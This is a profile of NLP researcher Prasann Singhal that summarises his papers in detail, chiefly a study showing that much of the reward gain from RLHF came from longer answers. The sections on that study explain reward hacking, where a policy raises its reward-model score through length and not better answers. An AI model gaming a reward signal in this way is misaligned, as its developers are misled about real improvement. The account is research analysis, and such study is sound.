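# Prasann Singhal: language-model research at UT Austin and after

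## Who is Prasann Singhal, and what has his career been so far?

Prasann Singhal is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science concerned with programs that read and write human language. Nearly all of his published research dates from his undergraduate years at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin), where Greg Durrett, then a professor of computer science, advised him. His best-known paper, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI developers use to make chatbots more helpful by rewarding the kinds of answers people say they prefer. Singhal and his colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement in the settings they tested came from longer answers.

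The 2024 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) selected that paper for an oral spotlight, one of 22 among 299 accepted papers, according to Durrett's CV. All three invited talks that Singhal lists were also about the paper: at a seminar of the Lisbon engineering school IST and the translation company Unbabel in November 2023, at UT Austin in February 2024, and at the company Scale AI in July 2024.

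### From UT Austin to Berkeley

Singhal majored in computer science and linguistics. In autumn 2021 he joined the TAUR Lab, Durrett's research group, as an undergraduate research assistant. According to his website, he had taken part in nearly 20 hackathons (short, intensive programming events) before he started research. He also spent three years setting up and running computer science classes in local elementary and junior high schools.

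His first paper appeared about a year after he joined the lab. His entry in dblp, a large computer science bibliography, listed eight papers as of January 2026. He is first or joint first author of five, four of which came out between October 2022 and May 2024, while he was also taking undergraduate courses. Those four cover how to predict which models will fail on unfamiliar data, how to pick the best of many machine-written candidate texts, how answer length affects RLHF, and how to train on human preferences with fewer human labels. All four later appeared at peer-reviewed conferences.

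In the summer and autumn of 2024, Singhal was a research intern and part-time researcher at Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies training data to AI developers. Julia Shuieh and Singhal share first authorship of *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), the fifth of his first-author papers. They and their four co-authors, who all give Scale AI as their affiliation, planted misleading patterns in training data and compared how three training methods performed. It is the only one of the eight papers that Durrett did not co-author, though the authors thank him for feedback.

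That autumn Singhal was a teaching assistant for CS 388, UT Austin's graduate course in NLP, a job that more often goes to graduate students. He had mentored other students in the university's Directed Reading Program in the spring. He reviewed papers for the NLP conference EMNLP in 2022 and for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

In December 2024 he won the 2025 Outstanding Undergraduate Researcher Award from the Computing Research Association, which promotes computing research in North America. According to New India Abroad's *2 Indian-Americans get computing research awards*, faculty members nominate the candidates, and each winner receives up to $1,500 toward attending a research conference. The report credits Singhal with identifying limitations of RLHF and developing a new fine-tuning approach. These are presumably the length study and the preference-training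 method that followed it.

UC San Diego's *Computer Science Undergrad Earns Top Honors in Prestigious Competition* (2025), an article about another of that year's winners, lists eight winners, eight runners-up, 24 finalists and a large group of honorable mentions for the award. Singhal was among the winners, according to UT Austin's *Record Number of Computer Science Undergraduates Earn Research Recognition* (2025). In that article, Don Fussell, who chairs the computer science department, said the department had produced one earlier winner, in 2008. Three other UT Austin students were recognized in the same round, one as a finalist and two with honorable mentions.

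As of January 2026, Singhal's website described him as an incoming PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, who would work with Sewon Min and Jacob Steinhardt. That description was probably some months old, because the heading still called him an undergraduate and the latest paper on the page dated from May 2025. His newest paper in the dblp list, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues), came out in September 2025 and gives his affiliation as UT Austin. This is weak evidence of where he was at the time, because authors often list the institution where they did the work. A start at Berkeley in autumn 2025 would fit these dates, but neither the website nor the paper confirms it.

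Both prospective advisers work on questions close to his own. Min, an assistant professor at Berkeley, completed a PhD at the University of Washington in 2024 with the thesis *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models*. Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences. SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI, describes his research on making machine learning systems reliable, safe to deploy and aligned with human intent, and lists him as chief executive of Transluce, an AI research organization. Singhal writes that he has lately become curious about how the makeup of training data changes what a model learns from different training algorithms, which is also the subject of the Scale AI paper.

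### Durrett and the co-authors

Durrett taught at UT Austin from 2017 to 2025 and is now an associate professor at New York University. Durrett says the group's research aims to give language models new capabilities, make them more reliable and assess what they produce. Durrett co-wrote seven of Singhal's eight papers and is listed last on six, a position that in this field usually marks the senior researcher. Durrett also has a connection to Berkeley, having completed a PhD there in 2016.

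Singhal's first two projects built on work that others in Durrett's circle had already begun. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (2022), Singhal, Jarad Forristal and colleagues asked whether a developer with about ten labeled examples of a new kind of text can tell which of several models will handle it best. Forristal, the joint first author, and Xi Ye, the third author, were also at UT Austin. Ye had already written with Durrett about whether explanations of a model's decisions are useful in practice, and the 2022 study used such explanations as a diagnostic tool.

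The next paper had a similar origin. In 2022 Jiacheng Xu, Siddhartha Jonnalagadda and Durrett had published a way to generate very large sets of candidate texts and store them as a lattice, a graph in which candidates share the words they have in common. Scoring so many candidates one by one was too slow to be practical. *EEL* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a fast way to score them together and keep the best. Xu had been publishing with Durrett since 2018 and was by then at Salesforce AI, the software company's research arm. Ye was again a co-author.

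Xu stayed on for the length study, and Tanya Goyal joined. Goyal had worked with Durrett since 2019, much of that time on factual errors in machine-written summaries. Goyal was at Princeton when the length study came out. Danqi Chen, a computer scientist at Princeton, lists Goyal as a postdoctoral researcher there in 2023–2024 and now an assistant professor at Cornell.

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) expanded the group beyond Durrett's long-standing co-authors. The paper proposes supplementing a limited number of human preference labels by training a second model to label more examples. Durrett and Goyal took part again, and two researchers joined them: Scott Niekum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Nathan Lambert, then at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute. Lambert and others had previously assembled one of the three datasets in the length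 study, a collection of technical questions with answers ranked by readers' votes.

Niekum is also the senior author of the September 2025 paper. Its first author, Yaswanth Chittepu, is at Massachusetts too, and Singhal is the second author. Chittepu and colleagues ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger and use the answers to adjust the training.

The two remaining papers are large group efforts with Singhal in the middle of the author list, so neither is good evidence of his own research direction. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) studies when step-by-step reasoning helps a model, and he is sixth of its ten authors. *ChartMuseum* (2025) tests how well models read charts, and he is seventh of fifteen.

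### The terms his papers rely on

Singhal's views on AI alignment appear in his papers, which use the word in a narrow, technical sense. In D2PO, Singhal and colleagues define the goal of alignment training as maximizing a reward that reflects what people value, which the developer cannot access directly. Most of his later work concerns what goes wrong when developers use an imperfect estimate of that reward instead.

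A language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then generate it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make it useful as an assistant, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages.

Suppose someone asks how to get a coffee stain out of a cotton shirt, and the model writes two answers, A and B. A person reads both and marks A as better. The two answers and the label make up a preference pair. From thousands of such pairs developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, R. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices like this:

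$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A, and a two-point gap gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

In the next stage, the reward model replaces the human judge. The language model being trained, now called the policy, writes answers to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the papers, updates the policy to raise its scores. Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the SFT model, because a policy trained only to raise the score can drift into strange or repetitive text.

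In the length study, Singhal and colleagues name two conditions for this to succeed. The reward model has to match human preferences, and the algorithm has to raise the reward without straying too far from a sensible starting point. The first condition fails when the reward model relies on a shortcut, a superficial feature used in place of what the task is meant to test. If the people judging laundry advice mostly chose the longer answer, perhaps because it covered more kinds of fabric, a reward model could match most of their labels by measuring length alone. The policy would then learn to write long answers about coffee stains, whether or not the extra sentences helped remove them.

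Shortcuts can arise without RLHF too. Shuieh and colleagues describe a question-answering dataset in which 90% of the correct answers include an irrelevant date, such as 1947, and none of the wrong answers do. A model trained on that data may learn to associate dates with correct answers and start adding them to its answers to questions that have nothing to do with history.

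## What did his first papers contribute?

Singhal's first two papers are about choosing cheaply, first among models and then among candidate texts.

### Ranking models from ten examples

Models that do equally well on familiar text can differ widely on a new kind of text. A large labeled test set would show which model performs best, but labeling takes time. In the out-of-domain study, published at the NLP conference EACL in May 2023, Singhal and colleagues limited themselves to ten labeled examples of the new kind of text and measured how often they could rank two models correctly.

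The obvious method, counting how many of the ten each model gets right, is noisy and often produces ties. They tested an alternative that starts from a guess about the shortcut a poor model might be using. One of their tasks is entailment, deciding whether one sentence implies another. A common shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. This shortcut fails on "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor", which does not imply "The manager knew the athlete".

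To detect the shortcut, they used attribution methods, which give each word a number for how much it contributed to a model's prediction. They combined these numbers into a single value, called a factor, that should be high when a model follows the shortcut. For a model M, they averaged it over the ten examples:

$$F(M) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} f(x_j, \phi_M(x_j))$$

Here $x_j$ is an example, $\phi_M(x_j)$ is the list of attributions for M's prediction on it, and $f$ turns that list into one number. The model with the higher average should do worse on the new text. On the sentence about the manager, three models had values of 0.31, 0.253 and −0.04. Only the third answered correctly, so accuracy on that sentence could not rank the other two, but the factor ranked all three correctly.

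To test this more widely, the team needed models whose true order they knew, so they further trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on varying small amounts of the new data. They then drew ten examples at random, hundreds of times, and checked each predicted order against the order on the full test set. Guessing is right about half the time.

The three main test sets target different shortcuts. HANS-SUB covers the word-for-word shortcut. HANS-CON covers the assumption that any complete clause in the first sentence is true, even after a word like "unless". PAWS pairs questions that use the same words in a different order, which misleads a model that judges similarity by word overlap. For each set, the team designed a factor around the words that matter, such as the swapped words in PAWS. The table gives the percentage of correct rankings for accuracy on the ten examples and for the best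 hand-designed factor, using three attribution methods.

| Ranking method | PAWS | HANS-SUB | HANS-CON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ten examples | 88.7 | 90.6 | 81.6 |
| Factor, SHAP attributions | 91.4 | 91.3 | 87.1 |
| Same factor, LIME attributions | 98.2 | 88.5 | 79.4 |
| Same factor, integrated gradients | 85.6 | 85.8 | 79.2 |

The paper's main comparison uses SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the words. With SHAP, the factors beat accuracy on all three datasets. The team chose SHAP because it performed best in these experiments, and the appendix of the preprint by Singhal and colleagues shows that the results depend heavily on that choice. With LIME, which approximates the model near each example with a simpler one, the factors beat accuracy only on PAWS. With integrated gradients, which uses the model's internal derivatives, they do worse than accuracy on all three.

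A developer would also have to guess the right shortcut. The factor that did best on HANS-SUB compares attributions on the words the two sentences share. It ranked models correctly 91.3% of the time on HANS-SUB, but only 60.5% on PAWS and 68.6% on HANS-CON. Using accuracy requires no such guess, and Singhal and colleagues concluded that it was the more reliable general option.

Factors were most useful for telling apart models that were nearly equal. In a separate test on artificial data, two models scored 95% and 98% on the full test set. Accuracy on ten examples ranked them correctly only 58% of the time, while a factor built around the relevant grammatical feature did so every time. But the team built that factor knowing exactly how the data had misled the models, which developers rarely know.

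Comparing models of different designs was harder. Accuracy on ten examples ranked RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa correctly 61% of the time, and two of the general-purpose factors reached 83%. But there were only three pairs of models per test set, and the factors tended to rank the same model higher whichever ten examples were used. On PAWS, the shared-word factor was right 99.6% of the time for one RoBERTa–ELECTRA pair and never right for another. The attributions clearly differed between designs, but the differences didn't reliably show which model was better.

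Later work on small test sets supports the caution about close pairs. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested several ways of choosing a few examples from a large benchmark. With ten examples from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, no method could correctly rank two models 3.5 percentage points apart at least 80% of the time. Ranking similar models often took as many as 250 examples, at which point random selection worked about as well as the specialized methods. Many of the models in the 2022 study were much further apart, which probably helps explain why ten examples worked so well there. The models for PAWS, for example, ranged from 35% to 90.8% accuracy.

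In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that most random subsets of a benchmark estimate models' scores well, but a few are far off. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so an unusually hard subset lowers all their scores together, and testing more models does not average the error away. This shared error should affect the models' ranking less than their individual scores, which suits the task Singhal and colleagues had set.

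### Why reranking is slow

Singhal's second paper, *EEL*, which appeared at the ACL conference in Toronto in July 2023, deals with a problem in text generation. Developers usually search for an output that the language model gives a high probability, but the most probable output is not always the one people would judge best. In one of the paper's examples, the most probable translation of a French sentence was "The U.S. economy has long been threatened by several factors", which scored 0.420 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. Another candidate, "For a long time, several factors have threatened the US economy", scored 0.683.

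Reranking can find the second translation. A developer generates many candidates, scores them with a separate model called a reranker, and keeps the one with the highest score. The reranker is usually a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it has to process every candidate in full. Reranking works best with many candidates, but each one adds computation.

Candidates usually come from beam search, which extends a fixed number of probable partial sentences side by side. A beam 50 wide gives 50 candidates. *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices* (Xu, Jonnalagadda and Durrett, 2022) describes a method that yields far more. It explores the most promising continuations first and merges candidates that have become similar, so they share the words that follow. The lattices in the EEL experiments held between 1,000 and 4,000 candidates of about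 40 tokens each, but only 431 distinct tokens on average. Scoring the candidates separately would mean processing 40,000 to 160,000 tokens, nearly all of them repeats.

### How EEL scores a whole lattice

EEL (Efficient Encoding of Lattices) encodes each token in the lattice once. For example, a lattice for translating a French sentence about heavy rain might have three slots with two words each: "Heavy" or "Strong", then "rain" or "rainfall", then "fell" or "came". Any word can follow any word in the slot before it, which gives eight sentences, from "Heavy rain fell" to "Strong rainfall came". Scoring these three-word sentences one by one takes 24 token encodings, while EEL encodes only the six tokens in the lattice.

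**The reranker.** EEL needs a reranker of a particular form, which Singhal and colleagues call a token-factored reranker. Its score for a candidate $y$ of $n$ tokens, given the source text $x$, is an average of scores for the individual tokens:

$$S(x, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s\big(f_c(x, y_{\le k})_k\big)$$

The Transformer $f_c$ turns token $k$ into a list of numbers that reflects its context, and the linear function $s$ turns that list into a score. The subscript in $y_{\le k}$ means that only the tokens up to and including $k$ count as context. "Heavy" therefore gets the same score in all four sentences that begin with it, so it needs to be encoded only once.

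A Transformer also needs each token's position in its sentence. If the six words are numbered in a row, "came" is sixth, though it is the third word of every sentence it appears in. EEL instead numbers each token one higher than the token before it on a path, so the six words are numbered 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. When paths of different lengths meet, a token could have several correct numbers, and EEL uses the one from the path it reaches first. On French-English translation, going back to ordinary numbering lowered the average score of the selected candidate from 0.695 to 0.655.

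**The attention mask.** The mask is a table of ones and zeros that controls which tokens can influence the encoding of which others. "Heavy" and "Strong" never occur in the same sentence, so neither should affect the other. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if token $j$ can directly follow token $i$, and 0 otherwise. With $l$ as the length of the longest path and $I$ as the identity matrix, the mask is:

$$C = \min\Big(I + \sum_{i=1}^{l} (A^T)^i,\ 1\Big)$$

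Each power of the matrix counts the routes between two tokens that take a given number of steps. The resulting mask has a 1 wherever one token can come before another in some sentence, and the identity matrix lets each token influence its own encoding. With the mask and position numbers, the Transformer scores all six words in a single pass.

The last step is a search that finds the best sentence without listing all eight. Suppose the scores are 0.8 for "Heavy", 0.4 for "Strong", 0.9 for "rain", 0.6 for "rainfall", 0.7 for "fell" and 0.5 for "came". The best routes to "rain" and "rainfall" both start with "Heavy", and they total 1.7 and 1.4. Both "fell" and "came" score higher after "rain", with totals of 2.4 and 2.2. The search picks "Heavy rain fell", which has an average score of 0.8.

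The search uses dynamic programming, keeping only the best route to each token and building on it. The amount of work this avoids grows quickly with sentence length. A lattice with 40 slots of two words each would hold over a trillion sentences but only 80 tokens, and the search would make one choice per token.

### Why the result is approximate

The search uses a single score for "rain", but a good reranker would score it differently after "heavy" than after "strong", because "heavy rain" is ordinary English and "strong rain" is not. The lattice has only one encoding of "rain", and the mask described above allows both "Heavy" and "Strong" to influence it at once, which happens in no actual sentence. If paths never rejoin after separating, this problem doesn't arise, and EEL gives exactly the same scores as separate encoding.

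For lattices in which paths meet, Singhal and colleagues introduced a single-context mask. The mask randomly keeps one predecessor for each token and ignores the others, which amounts to reranking only the sentences that remain. In the rain example, two of the eight sentences remain, one ending in "fell" and one in "came". "Heavy rain fell" is one of them only if the mask links "fell" to "rain" and "rain" to "Heavy", which has a one in four chance if both options are equally likely at each link.

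The eight-mask variant makes eight independent draws and keeps the highest-scoring sentence. In the example, the chance that at least one draw includes "Heavy rain fell" is $1 - (3/4)^8$, or about 90%. The real lattices typically had 15 or more points where paths met, among several hundred tokens, so most tokens had one predecessor. When a draw excluded the best path, a similar one often remained. Position numbers could still be slightly wrong where paths met, and more masks do not fix this.

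### Speed and quality in the tests

The team timed EEL on French-to-English translation. They first measured how highly the reranker rated the candidates EEL found. A random path through the lattice scored 0.605 on average. The last column below includes the average time needed to generate the candidates, which was 4.135 seconds for a lattice and 3.670 seconds for a 50-wide beam search.

| Candidates scored | Reranker score | Reranking time (seconds) | Total with generation (seconds) |
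|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, every path | 0.743 | 17.950 | 22.1 |
| Lattice, EEL with one mask | 0.695 | 0.091 | 4.2 |
| Lattice, EEL with eight masks | 0.720 | 0.252 | 4.4 |
| Lattice, 32 random paths | 0.716 | 0.695 | 4.8 |
| 50-wide beam, every candidate | 0.706 | 1.051 | 4.7 |

With one mask, reranking was almost 200 times faster than scoring every path and captured about two-thirds of the possible improvement over a random choice. With eight masks, it captured about five-sixths of that improvement and was still about 70 times faster. Sixteen masks raised the score only to 0.724.

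The gain is much smaller when generation time is included. The whole process is about five times faster than with exhaustive scoring of the lattice, and only slightly faster than beam search with every candidate scored. With eight masks, generating the lattice takes about 94% of the total time. Xu and colleagues had acknowledged that they measured their lattice method in search steps rather than clock time. The method is also harder to parallelize than beam search.

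Scoring 32 random paths is also more competitive with EEL than the headline speedup suggests. On French-English translation, it beat EEL with a single mask and came within 0.004 of EEL with eight masks, though it took almost three times as long as the eight-mask version. EEL had a clearer lead on English-Russian, where eight masks scored 0.862 and 32 random paths scored 0.838.

A high reranker score is useful only if the chosen text is also better by a separate measure, so Singhal and colleagues used COMET for translation, the number of different nouns for XSum news summaries, and a measure called PARENT for WebNLG, a task that turns database facts into sentences. For translation and WebNLG, they combined the reranker's score with the language model's probability. Higher is better on all three measures, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over reranked beam search.

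| Task | Reranked 50-wide beam | EEL, eight masks | Every lattice path scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-English | 0.689 | 0.674 | 0.698 |
| English-German | 0.576 | 0.545 | 0.574 |
| English-Russian | 0.562 | 0.593* | 0.614 |
| XSum | 8.63 | 11.05* | 11.24 |
| WebNLG | 0.664 | 0.670 | 0.691 |

EEL did better on Russian and XSum and worse on French-English and English-German. Its approximation explains only part of the losses, since even scoring every path in the lattice did not beat reranked beam search for German. EEL tended to win where the lattice contained much better candidates than the beam. The best Russian translation in the lattice, chosen using human reference translations, scored 0.073 higher on COMET than the best one in the beam, compared with a difference of 0.013 for German.

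The XSum result is limited evidence about the quality of the summaries, because Singhal and colleagues chose the noun count as a test case and state that it is not a standard for good summarization. In the translation experiment, the team trained the reranker to predict COMET scores and then used COMET to evaluate the translations it chose, so the results do not directly show that people would prefer them.

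The search can also return several different candidates. After each round, it lowers the scores of tokens it has already used, so the next round favors other wording. On XSum, the first five summaries chosen this way did better than beam search with a width of 12 on both variety and predicted noun count.

### What EEL requires

EEL requires rerankers in the token-factored form. Many existing rerankers combine information from the whole sentence before producing a score, so developers would have to retrain them. Retraining need not make them less accurate. When Singhal and colleagues converted the translation reranker COMET-QE, its rank correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.479 to 0.477. But retraining takes data and tuning. The team trained its own translation reranker on nearly a million scored translations.

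EEL is best suited to rerankers that read in one direction, because a version in which later words could also influence earlier ones gave a worse approximation. The experiments did not cover goals such as making text simpler or more formal, and the authors cautioned that results might differ for other kinds of languages.

EEL's most basic requirement is a model that can predict which text people will judge better. EEL cannot help where there is too little data to train such a model, or where only human judgment is adequate. Singhal and colleagues suggested that RLHF could make these models more widely available, which they saw as a promising way to extend EEL to new tasks. Singhal's next paper studied the reward models used in RLHF.

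## What did he find about answer length in RLHF?

By 2023 several research groups had noticed that language models write longer answers after RLHF. Most treated the extra length as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, an October 2023 preprint, Singhal and colleagues asked whether RLHF was improving answers or mostly lengthening them.

Two examples from the paper show why this is hard to judge by eye. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave a single sentence about muscle memory. After RLHF, the model listed muscle control, discomfort, safety, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. That answer mentions more factors, but it isn't clearly better. Asked which of four mixtures a magnet can separate, the starting model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails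 and aluminum nails, then spent most of a long paragraph on the other options.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong push

Training with the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the gap between two answers' scores, fits the reward model to the recorded choices, whatever the reasons behind them. In WebGPT, one of the three datasets in the study, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. A reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would fit those labels best by scoring the longer one 0.23 points higher. The gap is small, but it always favors length, and the next stage of training pushes the language model toward whatever raises the score.

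In that stage, PPO adjusts the policy to maximize the reward minus a penalty:

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)\ \|\ \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the SFT model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from that model. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. If a typical answer is now 100 times as probable as before, the divergence is about 4.6, which lowers the reward by about 0.18 points at the study's standard $\lambda$ of 0.04.

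In reward hacking, a policy raises its score without getting better at what its developers wanted the score to measure. The KL penalty limits this, but it penalizes useful and useless changes alike. A policy can still raise its score by writing more, as long as the extra text resembles what the SFT model might have written.

### Comparing answers of the same length

Singhal and colleagues used SFT versions of Llama-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. They chose three helpfulness datasets whose labels came from different kinds of sources.

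| Dataset | Content | Source of the labels | Pairs | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | General questions | Human annotators | 19,600 | 55.7% |
| Stack | Technical questions | Readers' upvotes | 100,000 | 59.6% |
| RLCD | Conversations with an assistant | Prompts asking a model for better and worse answers | 40,000 | 63.1% |

To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher reward, the team sorted answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bucket. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by its number of answers. Suppose 100-token answers score 1 and 200-token answers score 2, both before and after training. A policy that switches from short answers to long ones gains one point overall but nothing within either bucket. Dividing the weighted average by the total gain estimates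 the share of the gain that came from something other than length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at matched length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The WebGPT figure is striking but not very reliable, because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few buckets held both old and new ones. For a better comparison, the team tripled $\lambda$ to 0.12, which kept the policy closer to its starting point. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD, so length still accounted for most of it on WebGPT and RLCD. In the paper's introduction, the team goes further and says the improvements in two settings disappear at matched length, which fits WebGPT better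 than RLCD.

Stack may look better partly because its answers had less room to grow. The SFT model's answers were already about 200 tokens long, and the team capped length at 256.

### Rewarding nothing but length

The matched comparison relies on the reward model's scores, which might miss improvements that a judge would see. So the team also had AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, choose between pairs of answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset. Standard PPO beat the SFT model on all three datasets.

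They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly the target length $L$. For WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 118 tokens gets a reward of $1 - |118/156 - 1|$, or about 0.76, whether it is right or wrong. An answer of 230 tokens gets only about 0.53.

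The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with average length in tokens in parentheses. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from 50%.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 58%* (230) | 58%* (257) | 63%* (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56%* (118) | 59%* (252) | 64%* (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58%* (248) | 51% (163) |
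| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57%* (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. With 500 comparisons, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

The simulated judges may simply like long answers. Singhal and colleagues raised this objection themselves, and later evidence about similar judges supports it. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), correcting the AlpacaEval benchmark for length raised its agreement with a ranking based on people's votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

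The last row of the table is a control for this bias. For each prompt, the team drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, which adds length without further training. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those from length-only PPO but did no better than chance, so the judges' preference for length cannot explain the whole result there. On Stack, the control reached 57%, almost as high as either kind of PPO, so that preference could account for nearly all of the apparent improvement.

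On WebGPT and RLCD, length-only training must have changed something besides length, although its reward measured nothing else. Singhal and his coauthors suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and other filler, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. The weaker results without the penalty fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly. In any case, a higher win rate is poor evidence that a reward model has learned what people value, since a reward based only on length produced the same win rate.

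### Attempts to remove the effect

To test whether PPO itself caused the extra length, the team tried a larger KL penalty, dropping overlong answers from training, subtracting points for length, and rescaling the rewards to steady training. On WebGPT, rescaling cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 and still won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO, so the extra hundred tokens had made almost no difference to the judges' preferences. On the other two datasets, every modified version that trained successfully did significantly worse than standard PPO. Penalizing length or dropping long answers often stopped the reward from rising. In every successful run, answers were still longer than the SFT model's.

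That pointed to the reward models. The team had each one score eight answers to the same prompt and measured the correlation between score and length, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also measured accuracy, or how often each model picked the preferred answer in pairs it had not been trained on.

| Reward model | WebGPT: accuracy, correlation | Stack: accuracy, correlation | RLCD: accuracy, correlation |
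|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced data | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Added mismatched answers | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

To balance the data, the team discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on the balanced data was barely more accurate than chance, which suggests that the standard model had relied mostly on length. Some of the drop in accuracy may be due to the smaller dataset. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed.

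Balancing worked best on Stack, despite the lower accuracy. PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203, and they won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. This is the study's best evidence that RLHF can improve answers without lengthening them. Singhal and his coauthors suggest that technical questions may have features besides length that are easy to learn.

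The other approach in the table added pairs in which the worse answer belonged to a different question, which teaches the model to check relevance. It weakened the link with length without reducing accuracy, but the results after PPO were mixed. Against standard PPO, it scored 58% on Stack, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

To find out why length was so hard to remove, the team followed each training pair over several passes through the data and recorded the gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. In the pairs it confidently got right, the preferred answer was usually longer, and in the overwhelming majority of those it confidently got wrong, the rejected answer was longer. The team attributes this to reward models finding most preferences hard to learn and relying heavily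 on a small number of easy examples in which length gives the right result.

### How far the conclusions reach

Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward models they studied captured only shallow aspects of human preferences, and that this cast doubt on reported improvements from PPO. They called for better preference data and for evaluations that examine specific features of answers. They did not claim that length is always a flaw, since a longer answer may be more informative.

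The evidence comes from small models, and no human judges compared the final answers. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate, which suggests that size was not the main obstacle, although the increase in size was small. DPO, which has no separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three datasets. On WebGPT, they went from 100 to 164 tokens.

The finding does not hold for every goal. When the team trained a reward model on harmlessness instead of helpfulness, longer answers scored slightly lower (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO did not make answers longer. A refusal is short and usually harmless. The policy's answers eventually became strange, though, so this reward model probably relied on other shortcuts.

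### What later work has changed

Later research has confirmed that length can distort reward models, but the bias no longer always favors long answers, and reward models are not its only source. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems, comparing a wrong answer to each problem with two correct ones, one concise and the other padded to more than twice the length. All five models showed a length bias. An older one favored padding, as in Singhal's experiments. The developers of several newer ones had selected training data to avoid that bias but overcorrected, so these models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long.

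The bias also looks weaker than it was in 2023. When Fein and colleagues compared many answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged about 0.10 in absolute value, versus 0.55 to 0.72 in the length study. The two studies used different prompts and answers, so the comparison is rough.

A more basic dispute is whether judges prefer longer answers because of their length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge answers they had altered in controlled ways. Pasting the same answer three times made it lose to the original, while asking for more detail made answers win more often. They concluded that judges reward the added information, and that length matters mainly because longer answers tend to contain more of it. This fits Singhal's finding that picking the longest answer was not enough on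 two of the datasets. But readers don't always want more information. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter one.

Newer forms of reinforcement learning can lengthen answers even when longer answers earn no extra reward. Many developers now train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced part of the growth in length to GRPO's formula, which divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its number of tokens. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore receives a tenth of the penalty of a token in a 100-token one. Removing the division made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy.

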